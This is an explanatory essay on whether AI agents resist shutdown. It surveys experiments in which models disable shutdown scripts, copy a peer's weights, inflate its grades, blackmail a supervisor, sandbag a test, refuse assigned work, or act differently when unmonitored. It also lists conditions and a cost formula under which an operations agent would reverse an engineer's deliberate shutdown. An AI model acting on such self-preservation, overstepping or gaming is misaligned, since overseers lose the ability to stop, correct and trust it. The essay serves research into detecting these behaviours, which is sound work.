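The second step holds only under certain conditions. The agent has to represent the shutdown as something that may happen, expect it to get in the way of the task, and be able to do something about it. A simplified version of a model by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad discusses, makes this precise. Let g be the probability of shutdown if the agent does nothing, and f the lower probability if it tries to prevent it. Let u be the value the agent places on what happens if it keeps running, and s the value it places on what happens if it is off. Trying to prevent the shutdown then raises the expected value by

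(g − f) × (u − s).

Suppose the agent with a report due on Friday and a shutdown planned for Thursday cares only about whether the report gets finished. The chance of that is 0.9 if the agent keeps running and 0.1 if it doesn't, since a colleague might finish the report instead. Shutdown is certain if the agent does nothing (g = 1), and interfering would halve the risk (f = 0.5). The gain from interfering is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4, even though the agent places no value on its own existence.

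The gain is zero if the agent cannot affect the shutdown (f = g) or if the colleague would finish the report just as reliably (s = u). If the colleague would finish it more reliably, the gain is negative and the agent has a reason to cause the shutdown.

An agent may also care about obeying the engineer. If it assigns a penalty c to tampering with the off switch, it tampers only when it would gain more than c. Thornley in effect assumes that c is zero, because his agents care only about the outcome. Thorstad questions whether real agents have to be like this. His example is a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when asked.

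Thorstad's main objection to the three-step argument is similar. An agent may have many goals, including respecting what people want, so showing that self-preservation helps with one of them doesn't show that it helps overall. The three-step argument therefore gives a reason to expect some agents to resist, but no basis for predicting how common resistance will be.

### Palisade's shutdown experiments

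Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials for Palisade Research, an AI safety group. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model received a message that requesting the next problem would shut it down. It had enough access to the computer to interfere with the shutdown, and the researchers counted it as resisting if it still answered later problems.

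According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. The set-up meets all the conditions of the instrumental argument, because the model received a warning of the shutdown, could prevent it, and would leave problems unsolved if it shut down. Nobody had told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than solving the problems.

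The researchers then added an instruction to the user's message telling the model to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. A clearer version, which said to comply even if this interfered with the task, left Grok 4's resistance at 67%. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% only when the instruction said that shutdown should have priority over "literally any other instruction".

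Schlatter and colleagues were also surprised to find that models consistently obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt. This is the text a model receives before the user's message, and developers normally put standing rules there. Some models interfered in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

The results depend heavily on the model and the wording. Thorstad points out that most of the resistance after a clear instruction to allow shutdown came from one of the thirteen models, and that all the trials used a single kind of task in which resistance did no real harm. The trials show that models can resist shutdown even when told to allow it, but they aren't a good guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use.

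### Google DeepMind's explanation

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* looked for the cause by studying Gemini 2.5 Pro in a close copy of Palisade's environment. The researchers used a stricter test, counting a model as compliant only if it immediately requested the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. They counted saving its answers first, or just looking at the files on the computer, as non-compliance. Their non-compliance figures therefore include much harmless behaviour that Palisade would not have counted as resistance.

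With no instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied with shutdown in 7% of 1,000 trials. When the user's message warned that a shutdown might come and told the model to allow it, compliance rose to 84%. In the remaining trials, the model's written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or keeping the work it had done. The investigators then rewrote the instruction to say that shutdown took precedence over everything else and that the model should keep requesting problems, and compliance rose to 100%. They added the part about requesting problems because Gemini sometimes tried to accept the shutdown by doing nothing, which the test counted as a failure.

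The investigators also ran two tests that checked more directly for a wish to survive. In one, they told Gemini that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model, and it complied every time. In the other, they restored the original instructions but ordered the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini again complied in all 1,000 trials. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in these tests, with at least 500 trials each.

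A lack of resistance is better evidence that a model doesn't value survival as an end when the shutdown order comes after the task. Shutdown can't affect a finished task, so u = s in the formula and an agent that cares only about the task gains nothing by resisting. An agent that valued running for its own sake would still have a reason to resist. The test can't rule out a weak preference for running, or one that the model overrides in order to obey. For example, a model that resisted in 0.3% of trials would still have about a 5% chance of showing no resistance in 1,000 trials.

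The models may also not have treated the threat as real. In a third of the trials where Gemini didn't comply under the original instructions, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. It did the same in 89% of the failures after a warning, though there were fewer of these. A model that treats getting past a shutdown as a puzzle to solve has misread the situation, so its behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do when facing a real shutdown.

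### Ambiguous instructions or a weak motive?

Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions caused the result and that the environment was too confusing to measure any mild preference for survival. The investigators saw the result as evidence of a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, rather than of a model pursuing its own agenda.

A reader of the post objected that this missed the point of the instrumental argument. In the reader's view, the model recognises that staying on would help it finish, but gives this less weight than an explicit instruction to stop. Clear instructions would then fix each case someone had thought of but leave the reasoning behind it in place. The reader also expected training on longer tasks to strengthen such reasoning. One of the investigators replied that explaining the results required only a narrow version of this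 reasoning, in which a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt the task it has been given. The results provide no evidence that training has given the model a general tendency to preserve itself.

Both accounts predict what happened to Gemini, because a clear instruction removes the ambiguity and also gives a model that puts weight on obeying more reason not to interfere. In both, the model resisted because of its task. They differ on what to expect from more capable agents on longer tasks, which these experiments didn't test.

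Grok 4's resistance is harder to explain by ambiguity alone. It resisted shutdown in 67% of trials despite a seemingly clear instruction to comply even if this interfered with the task. Palisade's wording may still have left some room for confusion. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified instructions in its own environment, they worked less well than Google DeepMind's version, which also specified exactly how to comply. Google DeepMind didn't report testing its version on Grok 4. Most likely, Grok 4 gave the task more weight than the other models did, since it almost always complied once the instruction ranked shutdown above everything else. Its resistance would then be a means to finishing the task.

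A similar dispute surrounds a 2025 experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Google DeepMind researchers re-examined findings of this kind in March 2026. They attributed the behaviour largely to prompts that stressed how important it was for the model to achieve its goal. Without such language, the risk of scheming or sabotage fell to almost nothing. They also found that companies almost never write such prompts.

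### Models that protect other models

In Palisade's experiments, the task gave the model a reason to stay on. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) removed that reason by threatening a different model. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

The supplement to a follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the set-up. The tested model works for a fictional company and has a stored memory of playing trust games with a second AI agent, its "peer". That memory gives the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The company then assigns the model an apparently unrelated job. The job might be to grade the peer's work, which is so poor that an honest grade would lead to the peer's shutdown. It might instead be to help clear a server that holds the peer's weights. No one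 asks the model to protect the peer.

All eight models sometimes protected the peer from shutdown anyway. They inflated its grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to another server, and some behaved differently when they thought nobody was monitoring them. They protected even peers with a poor record, but did so more often for trusted ones. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, refusing work that would lead to the shutdown, calling it unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeals process.

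The instrumental argument doesn't obviously explain these results, because protecting the peer meant doing the assigned task badly, whether that was grading honestly or clearing the server. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team didn't know the cause. The possibilities they list include role-playing, patterns copied from training data, a concept of harm that safety training has made too broad, and a genuine motive to preserve peers.

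*Peer Preservation in LLMs* reports a replication with five of the eight models. In most scenarios, models again favoured their peers, and did so more strongly when the peer had a good record. The replicators then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. In the four models tested this way, protection of the human and the AI did not differ significantly. This counts against a special loyalty between AIs and fits better with a general reluctance to harm a colleague. Models could have learned that reluctance from human writing, but the replication didn't test where the behaviour comes from.

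The exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the results. The replicators ran only 50 trials per condition, and their results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points. The original researchers also got different results when they ran that model again with the same set-up, perhaps because Google had changed the model. The figure of 99.7% may no longer describe it.

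Misread instructions are also an unlikely explanation, at least for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. The replicators used another model to classify Kimi's written reasoning in the trials where it misbehaved. In 99% of them, Kimi recognised that its action conflicted with its instructions and gave a justification. More capable models didn't consistently show the behaviour more often. In the Qwen 3.5 family, smaller models generally protected peers more than larger ones did. More reasoning increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2.

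### Is there evidence of survival as an end?

Potter and colleagues also gave models the chance to prevent their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled the shutdown mechanism in 1% of trials when it was alone and in 31% when it had a peer. If it valued only its own survival, having a peer should have made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner" if it were gone, so some of this self-preservation may have been meant to help the peer.

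METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which is a little evidence against the idea that every agent is driven to protect its own run.

Training can make a model defend its own survival. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers fine-tuned on examples in which a model treats its continued operation as worth preserving. In one example, the model is asked whether it is alive. It says that it isn't alive biologically, then explains why its operation matters. The researchers tested the models in 36 conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events, and a judge model scored self-preserving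 reasoning and actions from 1 to 10. One conversation scored 8 because the model argued clearly in its own favour, though it did not refuse or deceive.

The arguments in the training examples appealed to practical losses, such as accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished work. Someone who values survival only as a means could make the same arguments. A model's arguments in its own defence therefore don't show whether it values survival as an end, even when researchers have trained it to value its continued operation.

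### How current models respond to shutdown requests

The most recent broad test is *ShutdownMod*, from October (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took recordings of AI agents working on software tasks, cut each one off partway through, inserted a shutdown request and recorded the next response of the model under test. Their six requests ranged from "Stop now, please" to a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget (its allowance of text). The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents.

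An agent has good reason to doubt some shutdown requests, because an attacker could plant one in a file the agent reads. The researchers therefore gave each agent a way to check the request's digital signature. The agent could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or ask for a check before deciding.

Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the agents failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench.

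The researchers also ran the benchmark tests without the signature check. In a separate test, they planted unauthorised shutdown requests in files and query results. The correct response to these was to keep working. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request, no signature check |
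|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of genuine shutdown requests when it couldn't verify them, but complied with all of them when it could, and it stopped for only one planted request. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed genuine requests without a check, but an attacker could have stopped it most of the time. Some apparent resistance to shutdown is therefore caution about who sent the request, and the model that obeys most often is not necessarily the safest.

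Caution doesn't explain every case. On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after the agent had checked the signature and confirmed that an authorised person had asked it to stop. These cases make up less than 1% of all SWE-chat tests.

The agents' stated reasons suggest several causes. In 26% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses that the researchers classified, the agent put the task first, and in another 8% it said the work was nearly finished. Both reasons fit an agent staying on as a means of finishing its task. In a further 19%, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which looks like a misunderstanding of the options. Kimi K3 treated one token-budget warning as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was suspicion of the request, at 39%. None of the main categories was a wish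 to go on existing. However, about half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason, and Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason doesn't establish an agent's motive.

Non-compliance also depended on when in the session the request came. On SWE-bench, it rose from 0.3% near the start to 1.2% near the end, when agents more often said that they had almost finished. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end.

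These low rates don't show that models have improved since Palisade's experiments. Palisade gave models the means to interfere with a shutdown mechanism, whereas ShutdownMod only asked them to stop. An agent that manipulated its operator into never sending the request would count as fully compliant. The tests also covered only software work and goals given in the agent's instructions, so they can't show how an agent would behave if it had acquired a goal of its own in training.

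The test also counted a response as compliant when the agent chose the stop option, without checking that any process ended. In a Kubernetes Deployment, the kubelet would restart the agent's program if it exited.

Anthropic's recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, rate the risk from misalignment in general and don't measure how often a model resists shutdown. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. The rating for Mythos 5.2, released in November, is still "low", and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

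Tests of current models are also weakened because the models increasingly recognise them. In *ShutdownMod*, outside judge models rated the SWE-chat sessions as no more test-like than real ones, but easily recognised the two benchmarks as tests. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that a judge model linked this awareness to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without such an estimate, it is hard to know how far good behaviour in a shutdown test would carry over to a real shutdown.

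## How can an observer tell which cause kept a service running?

Suppose an engineer shuts down an AI service on Friday evening and finds it running on Monday morning. The service is an agent that writes reports, and its model can read email and run commands. A controller may have restored the service, or a colleague may have switched it back on. The model may also have prevented the shutdown, for instance by disabling the shutdown script. In each case, the engineer would find the service answering requests as before.

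Four tests can help an observer find what kept the service running. She can replace the model with a trivial program, block the usual route to recovery, give the model information that no controller reads, or check the records of who changed what. The first three involve repeating the shutdown, so she should run them on an isolated copy of the service. On the live service, they would cut off customers, and a model looking for another way to stay on might find one.

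### Replacing the model with a trivial program

The engineer leaves the Deployment and permissions unchanged but replaces the model with a program that answers every request with "Hello". She then shuts the service down the same way. If it comes back, its return doesn't depend on anything the model does.

The trivial program has to match the original in everything the controllers respond to. It must pass the same health probes and request the same number of GPUs, because a program that needs no GPU could start on a machine where the original would have to wait for one.

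Even a fair replacement can hide a second cause, because the controllers may be enough to restore the service even if the original model was also trying to keep it running. Aditya and Gerson found similar masking in *Why Did My Model Do That*, when they asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's files revealed that its main client used its product for surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar, and the model disclosed concerns in the email in 65% of runs. Moving the company to Sweden lowered this only to 59%. After the researchers removed the stronger ethical and legal triggers, the same move lowered it from 19% to 3%. The engineer should therefore repeat her test with the original model running and the controllers switched off.

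People can cause the opposite error. If customers complain about losing the report writer, a colleague may restore it, but nobody will complain about losing a program that prints "Hello". The trivial program would stay down, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that the model had restored itself.

### Blocking the usual route

In *The Principles of Psychology*, William James (1918) compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and never go around it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if a wall is in the way, he climbs it or finds another route. James drew the same contrast between air bubbles, which stay trapped under an upturned jar of water, and a frog, which swims back down and escapes under the rim. Romeo and the frog can change their path to reach a fixed end, but the path of the filings and bubbles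 is fixed.

To test the service this way, the engineer blocks whatever normally restores it and watches for another attempt. A ReplicaSet controller behaves like the filings, because it repeats the same request later if the API server refuses to create a new pod. A model that tried something different after a refusal would behave more like Romeo. In Google DeepMind's shutdown experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes tried to remove the shutdown script's permission to run and sometimes to rename the file. A blocked-route test would prevent both and check whether the model looked for a third way.

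The test has to offer more than one option. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) criticises an experiment by Lynch and colleagues on 16 models because the models could preserve their goals only by acting harmfully. A model that takes the only available option may just be solving the immediate problem.

Switching to a second route when the first is blocked is also weak evidence of purpose if someone built in the second route beforehand. James describes a headless frog that wipes acid off its right knee with its right foot. If an experimenter amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Pflüger and Lewes, whom James cites, took this as a sign of purpose in the spinal cord. But James compares the precision of such movements to that of a jumping-jack, whose legs twitch whenever someone pulls the string.

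Clusters also have built-in alternative recovery routes, such as Argo CD recreating a deleted Deployment, and from outside these could look like a determined search for a way to keep running. The engineer therefore needs a list of the installed routes before she can tell whether the system has found a new one. Even if it hasn't, the model may have had a motive but lacked the permission or skill to act on it.

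### Giving the model information

The engineer now puts a message in the agent's inbox announcing that the service will shut down on Thursday. She changes nothing that the controllers measure, such as the number of pods or the heartbeats. If the shutdown fails more often than without the message, something that can read the message must be responsible. She should also try a message about an unrelated shutdown, such as the office printer's, to check whether any unusual email disrupts the agent's work. Her colleagues must not see the message, because they might act on it.

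A model's response to the message doesn't establish its motive. Aditya and Gerson gave the model DeepSeek R1 an arithmetic test and a document stating that a score above 50% would lead to "unlearning" instead of deployment. R1 could have answered nearly every question correctly, but it scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs. Its written reasoning often showed confusion about whether the user wanted a low score, which could explain results that look like self-protection. When the researchers changed the materials to avoid suggesting that the user wanted a low score, the rate fell to 4.2%. For OpenAI's o3, it fell from 31.6% to zero, though the researchers were less confident about the cause because they couldn't read all of o3's reasoning.

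The researchers had tried a simpler correction, adding a sentence to explain that they wanted an accurate picture of R1's maximum ability, but R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. In many of these, it acknowledged the sentence in its reasoning and then argued for underperforming anyway. The engineer therefore has to check how the model interpreted her message as well as what it did next.

The engineer's message can also suggest the behaviour the test is meant to detect. In *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, Gerson and Aditya describe a test in which a model had to report on all the files in a folder. One file contained notes, supposedly from an earlier copy of the model, with a warning that mentioning certain files would lead to "corrective training" and an instruction to leave them out. A model that left them out might have been avoiding retraining or just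 following the instruction. The engineer's message should therefore announce the shutdown without hinting at a way to avoid it.

### Checking who changed the desired state

Kubernetes can log requests to the API server. According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, the log can show what happened, when, and which person, application or part of the control plane initiated it. If the ReplicaSet controller's account created a pod and the Deployment stayed the same, self-healing explains the service's return. If a colleague's account raised the replica count from zero to three, a person probably restored the service. If Argo CD's account made the change, the engineer has to check the Git history to find out who committed the description.

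This test is the only one of the four that can examine the original incident without repeating it, but it requires logging to have been on at the time. The API server logs nothing without a policy file, and a policy can exclude some events. At the Metadata level, the log records the account and the type of request but not its contents. It would show that someone updated the Deployment, but not that they changed the number of replicas from zero to three. A log that processes events in batches can drop some if they arrive too quickly. The log also misses anything that doesn't go through the API server, such as a change to a script inside a container.

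An observer may not be able to tell the cause from the account that sent a request. An agent may be using a developer's login, or the reverse. If the model emails a colleague to ask for the service back and the colleague restores it, only the colleague's name appears in the log.

### Would the system adapt if its actions had different effects?

The blocked-route and information tests both check whether a system responds to changed circumstances. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, if its actions influenced the world differently. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

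Their main example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. It chooses left or right and reaches the chosen square with probability p, but otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, the mouse has a 0.7 probability of getting the cheese if it goes right and 0.3 if it goes left, so it should go right. If the ice changes so that p = 0.25, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that wants the cheese will now go left if it has learned about the change; otherwise it has no reason to adapt.

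Suppose someone rigs a cluster so that every new pod triggers the deletion of two others. The replica controller finds too few pods and creates more, which makes the shortage worse. The number it creates changes with d − o, but its rule stays the same, because it has no input for the fact that creating pods now reduces their number. By this definition, the controller on its own is not an agent.

A planning model can be told that the effect of its action has changed. Suppose the report-writing agent has been delaying its shutdown by moving an entry in a shared calendar. The engineer tells it that moving the entry will now make the shutdown happen sooner. If the agent was moving the entry to gain time, it should stop. If it continues, it may be repeating a habit from training, or it may be treating the engineer's statement as false.

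A related test can show whether the agent wants to keep running for its own sake or only as a means to something else. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by what an agent would do if another action were sure to bring about the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so if they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them. The engineer could guarantee that a colleague will finish the report whatever happens to the agent. If the agent then stops delaying the shutdown, it was probably delaying it only to get the report finished.

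If the agent keeps delaying, it may value running for its own sake, or it may have another task that the engineer has overlooked. Kenton and colleagues point out that the results of their method depend on which variables the observer includes. An observer who leaves out what the agent ultimately values can mistake a step towards it for the final goal.

Ward and colleagues also give an example of how this kind of test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, in English, that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how. More plausibly, naming the explosive made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or give more weight to avoiding harm.

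### When designers or training did the adapting

A thermostat isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it wouldn't adapt if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. The same applies to the replica controller, since its engineers would have written a different rule if creating pods reduced the number of pods.

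Trained models are harder to classify. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, is generally not an agent once training has ended, because the policy is then fixed and only the training process would adapt. A language model's weights are usually fixed too, but the model can respond to new facts in its prompt. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 adapts robustly enough in this way for their test to apply. The weights are as fixed a rule as the controller's d − o, but they accept many more possible inputs, including descriptions of what the model's actions will do, which the controller does not receive.

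Training can also produce a habit that looks like planning. If training rewarded a model for finishing tasks, the model might learn to put off any interruption without predicting what the delay would achieve. It would then keep moving the calendar entry even after the engineer told it that this brought the shutdown forward. Different rewards might have prevented the habit, but developers would have to train another version of the model to check, which takes far more resources than sending a message. Observers who say that "the model" adapted should therefore say whether they mean the model during one session or the model together with its training.

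### Four cases compared

The table shows the probable result of each test in four cases. In the third case the service never went down, because the model disabled the shutdown script.

| Case | Trivial program replaces the model | Usual route blocked | Model learns of the shutdown | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller replaced a pod | comes back | stays down | no difference | ReplicaSet controller's account created the pod |
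| Agent resumed from saved state | comes back, but can't continue the task | task doesn't resume | no difference | agent platform's log shows that it reloaded the session |
| Model interfered with a shutdown script | shuts down as ordered | model may try another way | interference becomes more likely | agent's session log shows the command |
| Person restored the service | probably stays down | person may find another way | no difference | person's account changed the desired state |

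The platform restarts the resumed agent's program and fetches its saved session, as it would for the trivial program. The model's abilities matter only once it is running again, when it has to continue the half-written report. The agent can look the most determined to survive because it picks up that report where it left off.

Interference by a model is easy to confuse with restoration by a person using the first two tests, because the trivial program is likely to stay down in both cases and either a model or a person can look for a second route. The information test separates them if the engineer informs the model and her colleagues at different times. The records also help, unless the person acted at the model's request. Causes can also combine, as when an agent edits a record that a controller then enforces.

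### Experience, desire and the "real" goal

None of these tests can show whether a system experiences anything. James treated choosing means to pursue ends as the mark of a mind, but he recognised that an outside observer can't perceive the consciousness behind an act. His examples include an eye that closes when a cinder enters it, a person who throws out their hands on stumbling, and a passenger who runs for a train. All three acts suit the circumstances, but only the last is clearly voluntary. Similarly, the tests could provide good evidence that a model delayed its shutdown in order to keep running, but they couldn't show that it felt any desire to.

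A choice between staying on and stopping shows even less. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a small model had to choose KEEP or STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The researchers called a preference for KEEP "self-preservation-like" but did not take it as evidence of a motive or intention.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that there is no objective way to measure even goal-directedness. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a formal description fits a system. A mouse heading for cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The report writer might likewise be trying to keep its process running, finish the report or please the engineer. Further tests can rule out some descriptions, but an observer can always propose finer ones.

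Their argument is a good reason to doubt any claim to have found a model's one goal. It is less of a problem for the engineer, who wants to know whether a controller, a colleague or the model undid Friday's shutdown, because those explanations predict different test results even if the model's exact goal remains uncertain.

Examining a model's internal activity may eventually help. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent navigating grid worlds had internal states consistent with pursuing a goal. But altering its internal activity did not reliably change its behaviour, so the researchers couldn't establish that those states caused its actions.

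## What changes when an AI agent operates the infrastructure it runs on?

When a pod is missing, the ReplicaSet controller creates another without checking why. An AI operations agent first reads logs, measurements and records of recent changes to form a diagnosis. It then proposes or makes a change, sometimes to the desired state. It could therefore undo a shutdown that the controllers would have carried out, even a shutdown of the service it runs on.

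*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in which a new version of a payment service stores data in memory and never clears it. Payments slow down, the checkout program keeps retrying them, and the extra traffic makes the delays worse. Restarting a pod, as a kubelet would, frees the memory only for a while, but an agent could trace the problem to the new version and remove the cause by going back to the old one.

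Older diagnostic software put every incident through the same steps. An agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, and can hand the problem to a person if it lacks the evidence to continue. Fixed rules still make sense for familiar failures, and *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) reserves agents for incidents where the diagnosis depends on context. Its repair loop has eight stages, including checks on whether a person must approve the fix and whether the fix worked.

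Most published systems can't change anything. Zhao and colleagues classified 22 systems by what each one did in its developers' evaluation. Fourteen only advised people, six investigated with read-only access, and two could make changes within tight limits. Nobody had run a controlled comparison in production to measure whether either of those two improved recovery.

### What agents may do without approval

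*KubeIntellect* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini, 2025) is a research system that lets administrators manage a cluster by typing requests in ordinary language. A language model divides each request among specialised agents for logs, scaling, permissions and other areas. Together they can read, create, change, scale and delete the cluster's resources. If KubeIntellect has no tool for a request, it writes one in Python, tests it in a sandbox and saves it for reuse. In the paper's evaluation, 93% of its attempts to write a tool succeeded.

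KubeIntellect can act only within the permissions of its Kubernetes accounts, and it denies privileged requests from users with read-only access. It asks the user for clarification or approval when a request is ambiguous or risky. A clear request can apparently go ahead without a second confirmation, and the language model decides which requests are clear.

Microsoft sells an agent for site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping services running. The product, Azure SRE Agent, left preview in March 2026, according to Reimling's *Hitzefrei for On-Call* (2026). According to Microsoft's *Run modes*, the agent in Review mode proposes a change to the infrastructure and waits for an administrator to approve it, while in Autonomous mode it makes the change and reports it afterwards.

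The agent's general setting defaults to Review, but each incident response plan has its own setting, which defaults to Autonomous. A company that follows Microsoft's advice to use Review for production incidents therefore has to change that setting. Even in Review mode, the agent can send emails without approval, so it could in principle email someone to ask them to restore a service.

Permissions are a separate limit on the agent. According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, a new agent has read-only access until administrators choose which resources it may change. It can then restart, scale, create or reconfigure almost anything within that scope, but it never runs a delete command.

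AWS Ops Agent, formerly DevOps Agent, is stricter. It can start an investigation by itself when an alarm goes off, but AWS says "nothing runs until you approve". According to AWS's *What's new*, the ability to make changes dates from 25 August 2026 and is off by default.

Takayama (2026) tested AWS's agent a few days later in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. After each approval, the agent receives temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation. It restored a missing network route but couldn't restore a deleted firewall rule, because that operation wasn't on AWS's list of supported actions. It also won't delete resources, even with approval. Microsoft's and AWS's bans on deletion prevent some of the worst accidents, but they also make these agents better suited to restoring services than to removing them.

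### A hypothetical shutdown

In a hypothetical case, a company runs an operations agent instructed to keep the company's services available. The agent's program runs in its own small pod, but its language model runs on a separate service with three replicas, which also powers the company's chatbot. This model service is the agent's host. An engineer decides to retire the model and scales the service to zero replicas.

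The ReplicaSet controller deletes the three pods. The agent's program keeps running and switches to a backup model from an outside provider. The agent then finds that customers' requests are failing and that the replica count has just dropped from three to zero. It finds no explanation, concludes that someone made a mistake, and sets the count back to three. The controller creates three pods, and about eight minutes later the agent is using its old model again.

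An autoscaler would have left the manual zero in place, but the agent follows no such rule unless someone gives it one. For the agent to reverse the shutdown, all of these conditions have to hold:

- The model service is among the resources that the agent may change.
- The agent can change the number of replicas without approval.
- Its instructions are to maintain availability, with no exception for deliberate stops.
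- No record that it reads shows that the stop was intended.
- It can still act after the stop, for example through a backup model or a second copy in another cluster.

The last condition is easy to overlook. If the engineer had also stopped the agent's own pod and no other copy existed, nothing would have been left to reverse the shutdown.

AWS Ops Agent fails the second condition. Azure SRE Agent could meet it in Autonomous mode, but Microsoft provides the agent as a cloud service, so it probably runs outside the customer's cluster. An agent is more likely to meet all the conditions when a company hosts it itself. KubeIntellect, for example, runs in containers that Kubernetes manages, and an administrator could give it write access to the same cluster.

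The agent's decision might also be reasonable given what it knows. Let q be the probability that the stop was deliberate, L the cost of leaving a real outage unrepaired, and R the cost of reversing a deliberate stop. Restoring the service has the lower expected cost if

(1 − q) × L > q × R.

Suppose L is $10,000 and R is $30,000. If q is 0.2, the two sides are $8,000 and $6,000, so the agent should restore the service. If q is 0.3, they are $7,000 and $9,000, so it should leave the service stopped. An agent that optimizes only for availability in effect sets R to zero, so it restores the service if there is any chance that the stop was a mistake.

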